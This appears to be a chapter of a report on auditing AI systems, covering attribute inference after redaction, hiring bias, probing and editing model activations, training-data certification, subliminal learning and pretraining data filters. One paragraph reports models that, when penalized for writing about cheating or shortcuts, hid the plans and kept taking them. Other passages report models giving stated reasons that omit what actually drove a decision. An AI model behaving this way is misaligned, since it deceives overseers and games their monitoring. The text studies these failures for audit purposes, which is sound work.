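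*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies a regulator overseeing a company whose goals differ somewhat from hers. The company deploys a model too complex for her to understand fully, and she can learn only a limited amount about it. She has to decide whether to allow complex models at all and, if so, which of their properties to regulate.

Regulators could allow only models simple enough to inspect completely, such as a scorecard with a short list of approved inputs. "Unpacking the Black Box: Regulating Algorithmic Decisions" shows that this restriction is inefficient when the company's goals are close enough to the regulator's and complex models perform sufficiently better than simple ones. The restriction can be worthwhile if the goals differ greatly or a simple model is nearly as good.

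They find that when a regulator allows complex models, a general summary of how the model behaves is usually the wrong thing to ask for. For example, in an invented credit model, three inputs each add 5 points to an applicant's score and are equally common in two groups of equal size. Another 30 inputs each add half a point, and each is "yes" for 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. If the inputs are otherwise independent, the three large ones explain about four fifths of the variation in scores, so a standard explanation tool would list them first, even though they contribute nothing to the gap between the groups. The 30 small inputs create a 3-point gap, which a regulator would find immediately by comparing the groups' average scores.

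They recommend targeting oversight at the particular way the company's goals differ from the regulator's, which might show up as racial disparities or too many false positives. When they tested the theory on consumer lending, complex models with targeted oversight did better than simple, transparent ones by both the lender's and the regulator's standards.

The Meta settlement is close to this recommendation, since it targets disparities in ad delivery and leaves the rest of a complex system alone. It also shows how hard it is to choose the target, because a company can meet the measured requirement by making something unmeasured worse. The VRS met its disparity targets, but Imana and colleagues found that ads reached fewer different people and cost more. The reviewer received no data on either. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance in the number of people reached and requiring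 that total views not fall.

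## Do language models infer attributes that have been removed from a text?

Language models can often infer a removed attribute from the rest of a text, without being trained to do so. In hiring experiments, remaining clues to the attribute have shifted decisions by several percentage points, although the direction varies.

Most of the systems discussed so far used tables, which an auditor can check column by column. A résumé or a forum post has no such list of features. The usual substitute is redaction software, which deletes names, phone numbers, addresses and similar strings or replaces them with placeholders. The auditor can then certify that those strings are gone, but not that the remaining text reveals none of the attributes meant to be removed. The clues might include a regional word, a club or the way the author builds a sentence, and nobody can list them all in advance. Many clues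 are also information the reader needs. A recruiter, for example, needs to know which languages an applicant speaks and where she studied.

Inferring attributes from text also takes little effort. The networks that recognized race in X-rays first had to learn from labeled images, but a language model has already learned associations between words and people from its training text, so anyone can ask it for a guess. The same ability could let a model infer that a prompt comes from a test.

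### Guessing personal facts from ordinary writing

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They read the comments themselves and labeled eight attributes, including age, sex, location, occupation and income. Nine language models then guessed the attributes from the comments alone. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95 percent of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human labelers.

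GPT-4 inferred that a person lived in Melbourne from a complaint about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", a maneuver drivers use there. The phrase contains nothing that redaction software is designed to flag. When Staab and colleagues ran online comments through commercial anonymization tools, language models could still infer many attributes, including location and age, often from local slang.

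The 85 percent figure probably overstates what a typical profile reveals. Staab and colleagues chose forums where people were likely to disclose personal details, and they could label only the attributes that a careful human could work out. But the models they tested are three years old, and later work has moved from guessing attributes to identifying people. According to *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026), Lermen and colleagues showed in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) that agents built on language models can identify pseudonymous users at scale from what they write.

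### What a model can recover after redaction

*BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) measured how often a model can restore a specific redacted value. It used PrivacyLens, a benchmark of 493 records in which AI agents handle private information, each with a list of sensitive facts. The researchers blanked out the key value in a fact, such as a name or an amount of money, then showed a 32-billion-parameter model the redacted record and four possible values of the same kind. The three wrong values came from other records, and blind guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The test had 1,237 questions for each redaction method.

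| Redaction method | Value still readable in the record | Correct answers overall | Correct answers when the value was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 97.7% | 82.5% |
| Microsoft's Presidio, with placeholders | 46.4% | 79.0% | 66.6% |
| Replacement with plausible false values | 44.5% | 75.1% | 59.7% |
| A detector trained to find private details | 15.2% | 65.3% | 64.0% |

The trained detector left the value readable a third as often as Presidio did. But when the value had been removed, the model recovered it about equally often with either method. A larger model did no better against the trained detector, and a smaller one did about as well. False values worked better against the larger model, whose success rate fell to 48.5 percent, partly because it sometimes treated the false value as true and rejected all four options.

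This attacker had the unusual advantage of choosing from a short list. The sentence around the blank may also have made some options more plausible than others, so a run without the record would be a fairer baseline than 25 percent. Ma and colleagues also asked a person to judge, without any list, whether a reader could still infer each fact from the redacted text. The person judged that a reader could infer 24 to 53 percent of the facts, depending on the method, compared with 100 percent without redaction. Each percentage is based on only 17 facts. Still, in both tests, redaction hid a good deal of information, but deleting a value often failed to hide it.

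An auditor can't easily rely on another model to make this judgment. When Ma and colleagues gave a language model the same question and facts as a person, it agreed with the person barely more often than chance.

A language model that writes or edits a text can also add its own clues. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) combined 30 anonymous job-seeker profiles with 40 names and had several models write a German résumé for each combination. The profiles contained no information about gender, so any trace of it had to come from the assigned name. They then deleted the names and personal details, replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones, and trained a simple classifier on the remaining words.

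The classifier distinguished women's résumés from men's with an AUC of 0.900 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.754 for a small Qwen model. Its most reliable clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which all three models used more often for women. The redaction came too late because the name had already affected the models' word choice. Leaving the name out of the prompt would have prevented this leak.

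Leininger and colleagues used the same method to compare résumés written for German and Turkish names and found almost no difference, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.54 for those three models. Their classifier was deliberately simple, so a stronger one might distinguish them better.

### Dialect as a clue

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether clues affect decisions. It gave 12 models, from GPT2 to GPT4, pairs of texts in African American English and standard American English, and asked them to associate the speakers with adjectives and occupations. In some pairs, both texts had the same meaning. For example, one began "I be so happy when I wake up" and its counterpart began "I am so happy". None of the prompts mentioned the speaker's race.

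On average, the models associated occupations less strongly with speakers of African American English than with speakers of Standardized American English. Professor, psychologist and economist were among the jobs they associated least with African American English speakers, and cook, soldier and guard were among those they associated most. In hypothetical murder cases, the models chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text suggested that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the results.

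When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the answers were much more favorable. GPT3.5 and GPT4's strongest associations with African Americans were all positive, while their strongest associations with the dialect were all negative. An auditor who only asked the models about race would have missed the negative associations. Training with human feedback had widened the gap between the models' answers about African Americans and their responses to the dialect. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), also reported that larger models showed more covert prejudice but less overt prejudice.

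The tasks were artificial, since employers don't normally match occupations to tweets. The average association score for occupations was −0.046, where zero means no difference between the dialects. That score clearly differs from zero, but it can't be converted into a number of lost job offers.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three later models on 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated the texts on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between the dialects was larger when a model saw both texts together than when it rated each separately. An outcome test that scores applicants one at a time may therefore understate the bias of a model that an employer uses to rank them. Naming the dialect in the prompt also widened the gap. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models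 are more favorable when race is explicit, but both results could be right because a dialect label on a tweet is a different prompt from a direct question about African Americans.

### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

Earlier studies found that an instruction not to discriminate could remove most racial and gender bias from models' responses to hiring prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this for short, generic prompts. They gave models résumés that differed only in names or pronouns and asked whether to interview each candidate. Four open models had racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less.

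The researchers then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page, and kept the instructions against discrimination in every prompt. When the prompt included details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small, one of the open models, grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

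Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's description, but the gap stayed about the same size. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) also found that language models favored Black and female candidates, but that they penalized disabled ones. It traces the pattern partly to alignment training, in which developers shape a model's behavior. The dialect experiments found prejudice in the opposite direction, so an auditor can't assume that a model responds the same way to every clue about an attribute.

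Karvonen and Marks also tested a clue that redaction would normally leave in place. They added membership in a college's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, signaled a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory signaled a white one. The open models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges. The gaps reached 7.6 points across this test and another with a highly selective employer. A college also signals things other than race, such as prestige, so this comparison alone can't show that the models inferred race and acted on it.

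### Anonymous résumés in Singapore

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, studied résumés without names. They wrote one résumé for each of 100 real job advertisements in Singapore, then made 40 variants of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The additions suggested a man or woman who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. The work history and qualifications stayed the same.

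Models identified the intended ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and the intended gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980. The F1 score combines how many of a model's guesses are right with how many members of each group it finds, and 1 is perfect. Such high scores are unsurprising, because the researchers chose stereotypical markers on purpose. It is more informative to see which markers mattered. For Gemini 3 Flash, languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity, but gender emerged gradually:

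| Information in the résumé | F1 score for gender |
|---|---|
| Languages only | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.861 |
| All four kinds of marker | 0.980 |

Weak clues add up here as they do in the loan file with 100 inputs. A rule banning hobbies from résumés would make the guess less accurate but leave most of the information about gender in place.

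Eighteen models then compared each variant with the original résumé, which had no such section. A model's win rates for its most and least favored groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. When the models scored résumés separately, the corresponding gap in the share of jobs where a group reached the top score was 6.3 points. Chinese men did best on average, and Indian and Malay candidates tended to do worst. Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of eight groups, so the fairly consistent ranking across models is better evidence of bias than the size of the gap. The results for gender were mixed. In the direct comparisons, men did better than women among Chinese and Caucasian candidates but worse among Indian and Malay ones.

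Some markers may also indicate a candidate's abilities. Membership in a robotics club could suggest technical interest as well as that the applicant is male. Tan and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which only the stated languages varied, and the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models tested. None of the advertisements required a particular language, but a model might treat Mandarin as useful in Singapore. The test shows that the stated languages affected the result, but it can't separate the effect of a language's usefulness from a preference for an ethnic group.

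### What a name test can and cannot find

Auditors have several ways to examine a hiring model, and each answers a different question.

| Audit | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the names | Whether decisions depend on the name | Clues in the rest of the text |
| Swap names and hold the rest fixed | The effect of one name compared with another | The effect of clues that stay the same |
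| Read the model's stated reasoning | Attributes that the model gives as reasons | Influences that it does not mention |
| Probe its internal representation | Whether the model encodes the attribute | Whether the decision depends on it |
| Edit its internal representation | Whether changing the encoding changes the decision | Information encoded elsewhere in the model |

Swapping names is the most common of these tests because it isolates the effect of the name. If two résumés differ only in the name and the model consistently prefers one, the name must be the reason. But the test holds every other clue fixed, so it can't measure their effects.

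Suppose a model raises an applicant's chance of an interview by 1 percentage point for having a woman's name and lowers it by 6 points for listing a hobby that half of women and no men list. An auditor who swaps only the names will find that women gain 1 point. But among real applicants with equal qualifications, the hobby lowers women's chances by 3 points on average, leaving them 2 points worse off than men. The auditor would have measured the effect of the name correctly but would wrongly conclude that the model favors women.

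Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of clue in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They turned 2,484 résumés into versions for men and women from six ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Five models estimated each candidate's salary, once in the role of a regular recruiter and once as a senior hiring expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male version, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent.

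The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive wording. A woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", and a man as a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". On 300 of the résumés, the researchers varied the header and the wording separately and tested four models in both roles. A male header raised the salary estimate in four of the eight combinations of model and role, but male-coded wording raised it in all eight. An auditor who changed only the header would have found no clear effect in half of the combinations.

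The broader test is harder to interpret, however. A technical lead and a people manager may do different work, so a model could value one more highly without inferring anything about gender. The researchers also used a language model to generate these phrases and did not check with people how strongly the phrases suggest a man or a woman. An auditor who swaps names instead learns less about the total effect of gender clues but can better identify what caused the difference she finds.

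Even name tests on similar tasks give conflicting results. Keita and colleagues review one study in which a GPT model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones, and another in which three models favored female names in only 11.1 percent of cases. These conflicts, together with the effect of adding Meta's details to a prompt, suggest that an auditor should run the test with the employer's own prompt and model.

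### Can an auditor rely on the model's stated reasons?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor could search it for mentions of race or gender. Karvonen and Marks tried this on the prompts that had produced biased decisions, but neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of either attribute. They also looked more closely at 63 résumés for which changing the demographic signal had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and found no acknowledgment of this in its stated reasoning.

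Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unmentioned influences. Their procedure has three steps:

1. A language model reads a small sample of applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision.
2. For each factor, it writes two versions of an application, one that emphasizes the factor and one that removes it.
3. The researchers test whether decisions differ between the versions, then check how often the model under test gives the factor as a reason when its decision changes.

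A factor counted as unmentioned if the model cited it in at most 30 percent of those cases. In hiring, unmentioned factors shifted the seven models' interview rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Most of these factors were signs of gender or race, and the shifts again favored women and Black candidates.

Adding a sentence to a loan application saying that the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable problem when it rejected one version, but said good credit outweighed them when it approved the other. Either explanation would have looked reasonable to an auditor who saw only one version.

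Stated reasoning still has some use. Of the combinations of model and factor that did not qualify as unmentioned influences, 83 percent failed because the model cited the factor too often. If a hiring model gives an applicant's religion as a reason for rejection, the auditor has found something worth investigating, though she learns very little when the model doesn't mention religion.

Asking models to explain their decisions doesn't reliably make the decisions fairer. When Tan and colleagues asked for a short rationale, the average gap between the most and least favored groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in direct comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in separate scoring. Some models improved and others got worse, with no statistically significant pattern.

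Penalizing a model for what it writes could make its reasoning less informative. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) found that a model penalized for writing about its plans to cheat on tasks learned to hide the plans and often kept cheating. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) described a training run in which a model's written reasoning was accidentally subject to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Similarly, a developer who penalized a hiring model for mentioning race might get explanations that mention race less but decisions that are just as biased.

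### Reading and editing the internal representation

An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for the attribute there. As a language model processes a text, it represents each word or word fragment as long lists of numbers called activations. The auditor can train a simple predictor, called a probe, to infer an attribute such as race from these numbers. As with the X-ray networks, a successful probe doesn't show that race affects the model's answer.

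Suppose two models each summarize a résumé with two internal numbers, *q* for qualifications and *r* for race. On average, *r* is 3 for Black candidates and 1 for white candidates. The first model bases the chance of an interview on *q* alone. The second also adds 5 percentage points for each unit of *r*, which gives Black candidates a 10-point advantage. A probe can detect race equally well in both models. To tell them apart, an auditor can set *r* to 2 for everyone, which doesn't change the first model's decisions but removes the 10-point advantage from the second's.

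*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that differences between demographic groups were larger in models' internal representations than in their outputs. The paper concludes that tests of behavior underestimate the associations that models encode. That is a reasonable warning about what might emerge with other prompts, but one would also expect this result if the models encode some information that they don't use in their answers.

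Karvonen and Marks made an edit of this kind in the four open models. They first ran a set of invented scenarios through each model and compared its average activations for the two groups, such as candidates with names associated with Black and white people. After scaling the difference, they obtained a direction *u* in which the activations vary with race. They then changed every activation *v* to

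*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The edit moves every candidate to that midpoint and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers applied it at every layer of the model and every position in the text, for race and gender together. The edit is meant to change the model's decisions, whereas LEACE is meant to block linear predictors.

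In the realistic hiring prompts, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all. It also reduced the gap between graduates of different colleges, although the race direction came from invented scenarios unrelated to those colleges. This is the best evidence that the models treated the colleges partly as a sign of race. If only the colleges' prestige had mattered, removing a direction based on race should have had little effect.

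The edit had modest side effects. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. In settings that had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit did not work by making the models accept or reject nearly everyone.

An auditor can't assume that a direction derived from names represents only race, because names can also suggest social class. If editing the direction doesn't change the model's output, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use race, because it may encode race in other directions or in a nonlinear form. Editing random directions by a similar amount, as in the LEACE experiment on parts of speech, helps show whether an effect is specific to the attribute.

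The main practical limit is access to a model's internals. Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini by sending them prompts, but they edited only models whose weights are public. For a commercial model, an outside auditor needs the developer to provide that access or run the edit.

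## Does certifying what went into training show how a model will behave?

Knowing exactly what went into training is enough for a fair guess about some of what a model knows, but it doesn't establish how the model will behave. Models learn things that no single training document states, and a fact that a developer kept out of training can later appear in a prompt.

A certificate of training data is an appealing substitute for an auditor who can't read a model's internals, but outsiders have to take developers' claims about filtering that data on trust. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that some leading developers have said they filter out harmful content, but that none has given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how well this worked.

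### Proving which data a developer used

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check such claims without repeating the whole training run. The developer gives the auditor a transcript of the run. It contains the training data in order, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights from different stages of training. The auditor then makes up to three checks:

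1. She checks the starting point. The developer must derive its random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the documents, from cryptographic fingerprints of the documents themselves. Changing one character in one document produces an unrelated order, so a developer can't easily invent a second dataset that would have led to the same finished model.
2. She checks for memorization. A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it. For a sample of documents, she compares the model's error with its average error on text that it never trained on. The advantage should peak at the first checkpoint after the model saw the document.
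3. If a stretch of the run looks suspicious, she repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones.

With a 1 percent sample of documents, the first two checks use about 1.3 percent as much computing power as the original run. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model, the memorization check could distinguish accurately reported stretches of training from ones in which the developer had skipped as little as 5 percent of the data it claimed to use. The check can't detect data that the developer used but didn't report, because the auditor has no copy to test. Retraining can reveal such additions, but it would miss a modest amount added in a few stretches. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which is a large gap because developers now rely heavily on it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much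 of the data during training, so nobody knows the data in advance.

In this scheme, the auditor sees all of the developer's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids that. The developer first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the dataset and the model without revealing either. It then proves that the stated training algorithm, run on that dataset, produces that model. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines such a proof as one that an honest developer can always produce, that a developer without a suitable dataset can't produce, and that reveals nothing else about the data or the model. Some versions also enforce rules about the data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if the developer swaps in an example that the agreed policy doesn't allow.

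The obstacle to certifying training is the time the proof takes. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a small image network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take about six months, even if a GPT-2 step were no harder to prove. Liang and colleagues therefore leave the training process out of the proof. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the committed model scores on it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. This is an outcome test, with a guarantee that the developer didn't switch models after seeing the text.

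A proof of training also gives little evidence of where the dataset came from. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes, in line with earlier work, that the developer hasn't forged the dataset it commits to. Even a flawless proof establishes only that dataset *D* produced weights *W*, not how *W* responds to prompts. To predict behavior from *D* without running the model, an auditor would need a reliable theory of which data produce which abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes that relationship as not yet fully understood. Choi and colleagues make a more modest case for their proofs, that an auditor who knows the training data can target her tests better.

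### A city that no document names

Suppose a developer deletes every document that states a dangerous fact and proves that it trained only on the rest. The model might still work out the fact from hints in the remaining documents. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested this kind of inference in *Connecting the Dots* (2024).

The researchers gave five famous cities meaningless labels such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between a labeled city and a known one. They used 25,225 training examples, about 5,000 for each labeled city. A single distance places the city on a circle, and several distances narrow it to one point. To make the task harder, they used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away and added noise to the distances.

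When the researchers asked the fine-tuned models what City 50337 was, the models named the right city 56 percent of the time on average. The models could also use this knowledge to answer which food people commonly eat there, giving the correct food a probability of 57 percent when the wrong options came from neighboring countries. They answered both questions without writing out any reasoning, so an auditor reading their output would have seen no sign of the inference. GPT-3.5 did worse when it saw up to 200 of the examples in its prompt and had to answer immediately, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the cities during training.

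This is redundant encoding, with the information spread across documents instead of columns. An auditor who searched the training data for a statement that the hidden city is Paris would find none, and could truthfully certify that.

The experiment made the inference easier for the models because thousands of clean statements all pointed to one answer. On a harder task, where the models had to identify two unnamed arithmetic functions from mixed examples, they beat the baseline but still did poorly. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could make safety-relevant inferences this way. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models tried, and today's models are far more capable than either.

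Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, give a less contrived example. They trained small models on chess games in which neither king was ever in check, meaning under attack. They then showed the models positions from other games at the first check, when the player must deal with the attack. In 65 to 68 percent of these games, the models' top-ranked legal move was the one the human had played. For models trained on all kinds of games, the figure was 68 to 71 percent.

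The models trained without checks were worse at telling which replies were legal. Marosi and Antal tested models on pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, one legal only on the first board and the other only on the second. The smallest model trained without checks preferred the legal move on both boards in 65 percent of pairs and the largest in 78 percent, compared with 93 to 97 percent for the other models. The filter had removed part of the models' knowledge of the rule but little of their judgment about which legal move to play.

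### A preference that passes through numbers

In those two experiments, the remaining data at least concerned geography and chess. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a trait can pass between models through data that have no visible connection to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models, using these steps:

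1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats.
2. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and deleted any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these answers.
4. They asked the student about its favorite animal.

When the animal was a wolf and the student ran with its default instructions, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 percent to as much as 50.4 percent. An auditor could have read every line of the training data and correctly certified that it contained only numbers.

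The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights. A toy model with two weights, *u* and *v*, both starting at 0, illustrates why. Its answer to number questions is *u* + *v*, and its liking for wolves is *u*. Raising *u* to 1 produces a teacher that likes wolves, but also changes its answer to number questions from 0 to 1. Training a student that starts with both weights at 0 to copy that answer raises each to 0.5, because they affect the answer equally. The student's liking for wolves is now 0.5, although its training included no questions about animals. If a different model's liking for wolves were *u* − *v*, the same training would leave it at 0.

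*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the general condition. Let *εΔ* be the change that turned the original model into the teacher, where *Δ* is the direction of the change and *ε* its size, and let *δ* be the change in the student's weights. The student's squared distance from the teacher changes by

‖*δ*‖² − 2*ε*(*δ* · *Δ*)

For a small enough step, this is negative whenever *δ* points partly in the direction of *Δ*. It does in the toy model, because the teacher's numbers differ from the student's only through the change in *u*.

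Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which suggested that transfer might require shared starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that it doesn't. They trained many students and compared them with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of small open models. The last row pairs Pythia with another family, OLMo.

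| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

With this method, transfer between different models does occur but is usually slight. When students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word, and not just from its finished text, transfer was not consistently stronger between students and teachers that shared a model. Companies often train small models on large ones' probabilities, so the second result may matter more in practice.

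The main dispute is about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues saw it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, but not with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning, which is evidence against the effect being an artifact of LoRA. A bigger worry for auditors is Nief and colleagues' finding that the wolf preference nearly vanished when the student's system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed from the one used in training. With an empty system prompt, the share of answers that mentioned wolves never rose above about 13 percent, so an auditor who tested the student that way could have missed the trait.

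Tang and colleagues also looked for the signal in the numbers by replacing each one with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. These scrambled sequences still produced 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. An auditor might therefore notice unusual frequencies in some cases, but she couldn't tell from them which trait they carry.

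These experiments show that a description of the training data's subject matter leaves out important information. When a model generated the data, a useful certificate should also identify that model and describe how its developer trained it. The experiments mostly concern small models and harmless preferences, so they don't show that dangerous traits spread easily in practice.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge out

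The best evidence for data certificates comes from filters that remove a whole field of knowledge before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without text related to biological threats. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. Their strictest filter deleted every flagged document, 8.42 percent of those in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the final phase. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing power of training.

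The filter worked well. The researchers tested the models on a public set of questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the ones trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They did about as well on general knowledge as the one trained on unfiltered data.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas other researchers have usually needed only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which a well-meaning user might do, did not restore the knowledge.

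Deleting knowledge after training is much less reliable than filtering it out of the training data. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, taught a model fictional people's private details and then used standard methods to make it forget some of them. One method made the correct characters of a postcode extremely unlikely, so the researchers recovered up to 97 percent of the "forgotten" postcodes by always choosing the least likely letter or digit. Filtering leaves no such trace, because the model never learns the postcodes.

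But a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics, prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied abstract. A certificate about training data is therefore little help to an auditor assessing a model that can search the web, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find the information with a search tool, a person could find it too.

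One of their failed experiments gives another reason not to predict what a model knows from its training documents. They had another model rewrite the hazardous texts with false information, expecting this to confuse their models, but fine-tuning on the false texts often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect the texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

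### How long does a filter hold?

Three studies from 2026 all found that filters have a larger effect on larger models. Their results also suggest that anyone with the weights and suitable data can undo the effect with few resources.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual medical tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were deleted, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth. A certificate would need to specify the filtering method, because "we filtered out medicine" can describe two models with very different knowledge.

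Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that biologists use to study proteins. The filtered models became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but stayed about as good with other proteins. In the largest model, the decline was concentrated in retroviruses, and predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed. An auditor who knew only that the developer had removed every viral protein would probably have expected a drop for influenza too.

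Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the largest model's performance for $47 to $79 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing O'Brien's filter would also cost less than $100, provided the attacker already had suitable text and knew how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien's team describes the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning as strong resistance, while Maiwald's team emphasizes their low cost. Both descriptions are fair, because the filter is much harder to undo than other safeguards but still inexpensive for a determined attacker to undo.

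Marosi and Antal explain how filtering training data can have a growing effect and still become easier to reverse. As a filtered model improves on the rest of its data, it falls further behind an unfiltered model in the missing skill. But it also gains more of the general ability the skill depends on, so it needs fewer examples to catch up. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model after removing 97 percent of the text about the Rust programming language. It predicted Rust terms with 52 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent for an unfiltered model. When they restored the full data, the filtered model closed half the gap with 2.1 percent of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

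As a control, they taught chess models a scrambled version of the rule for escaping check. Models learning from scratch needed about the same amount of data for either rule. Models already trained on chess, but without the real rule, needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. This suggests that they learned the real rule with less data mostly because of what they already understood about chess, not because they were better at learning in general. Maiwald and colleagues found a different trend in proteins, where larger models needed a larger share of their original training data to recover. How well filters will work in the largest models is still uncertain.

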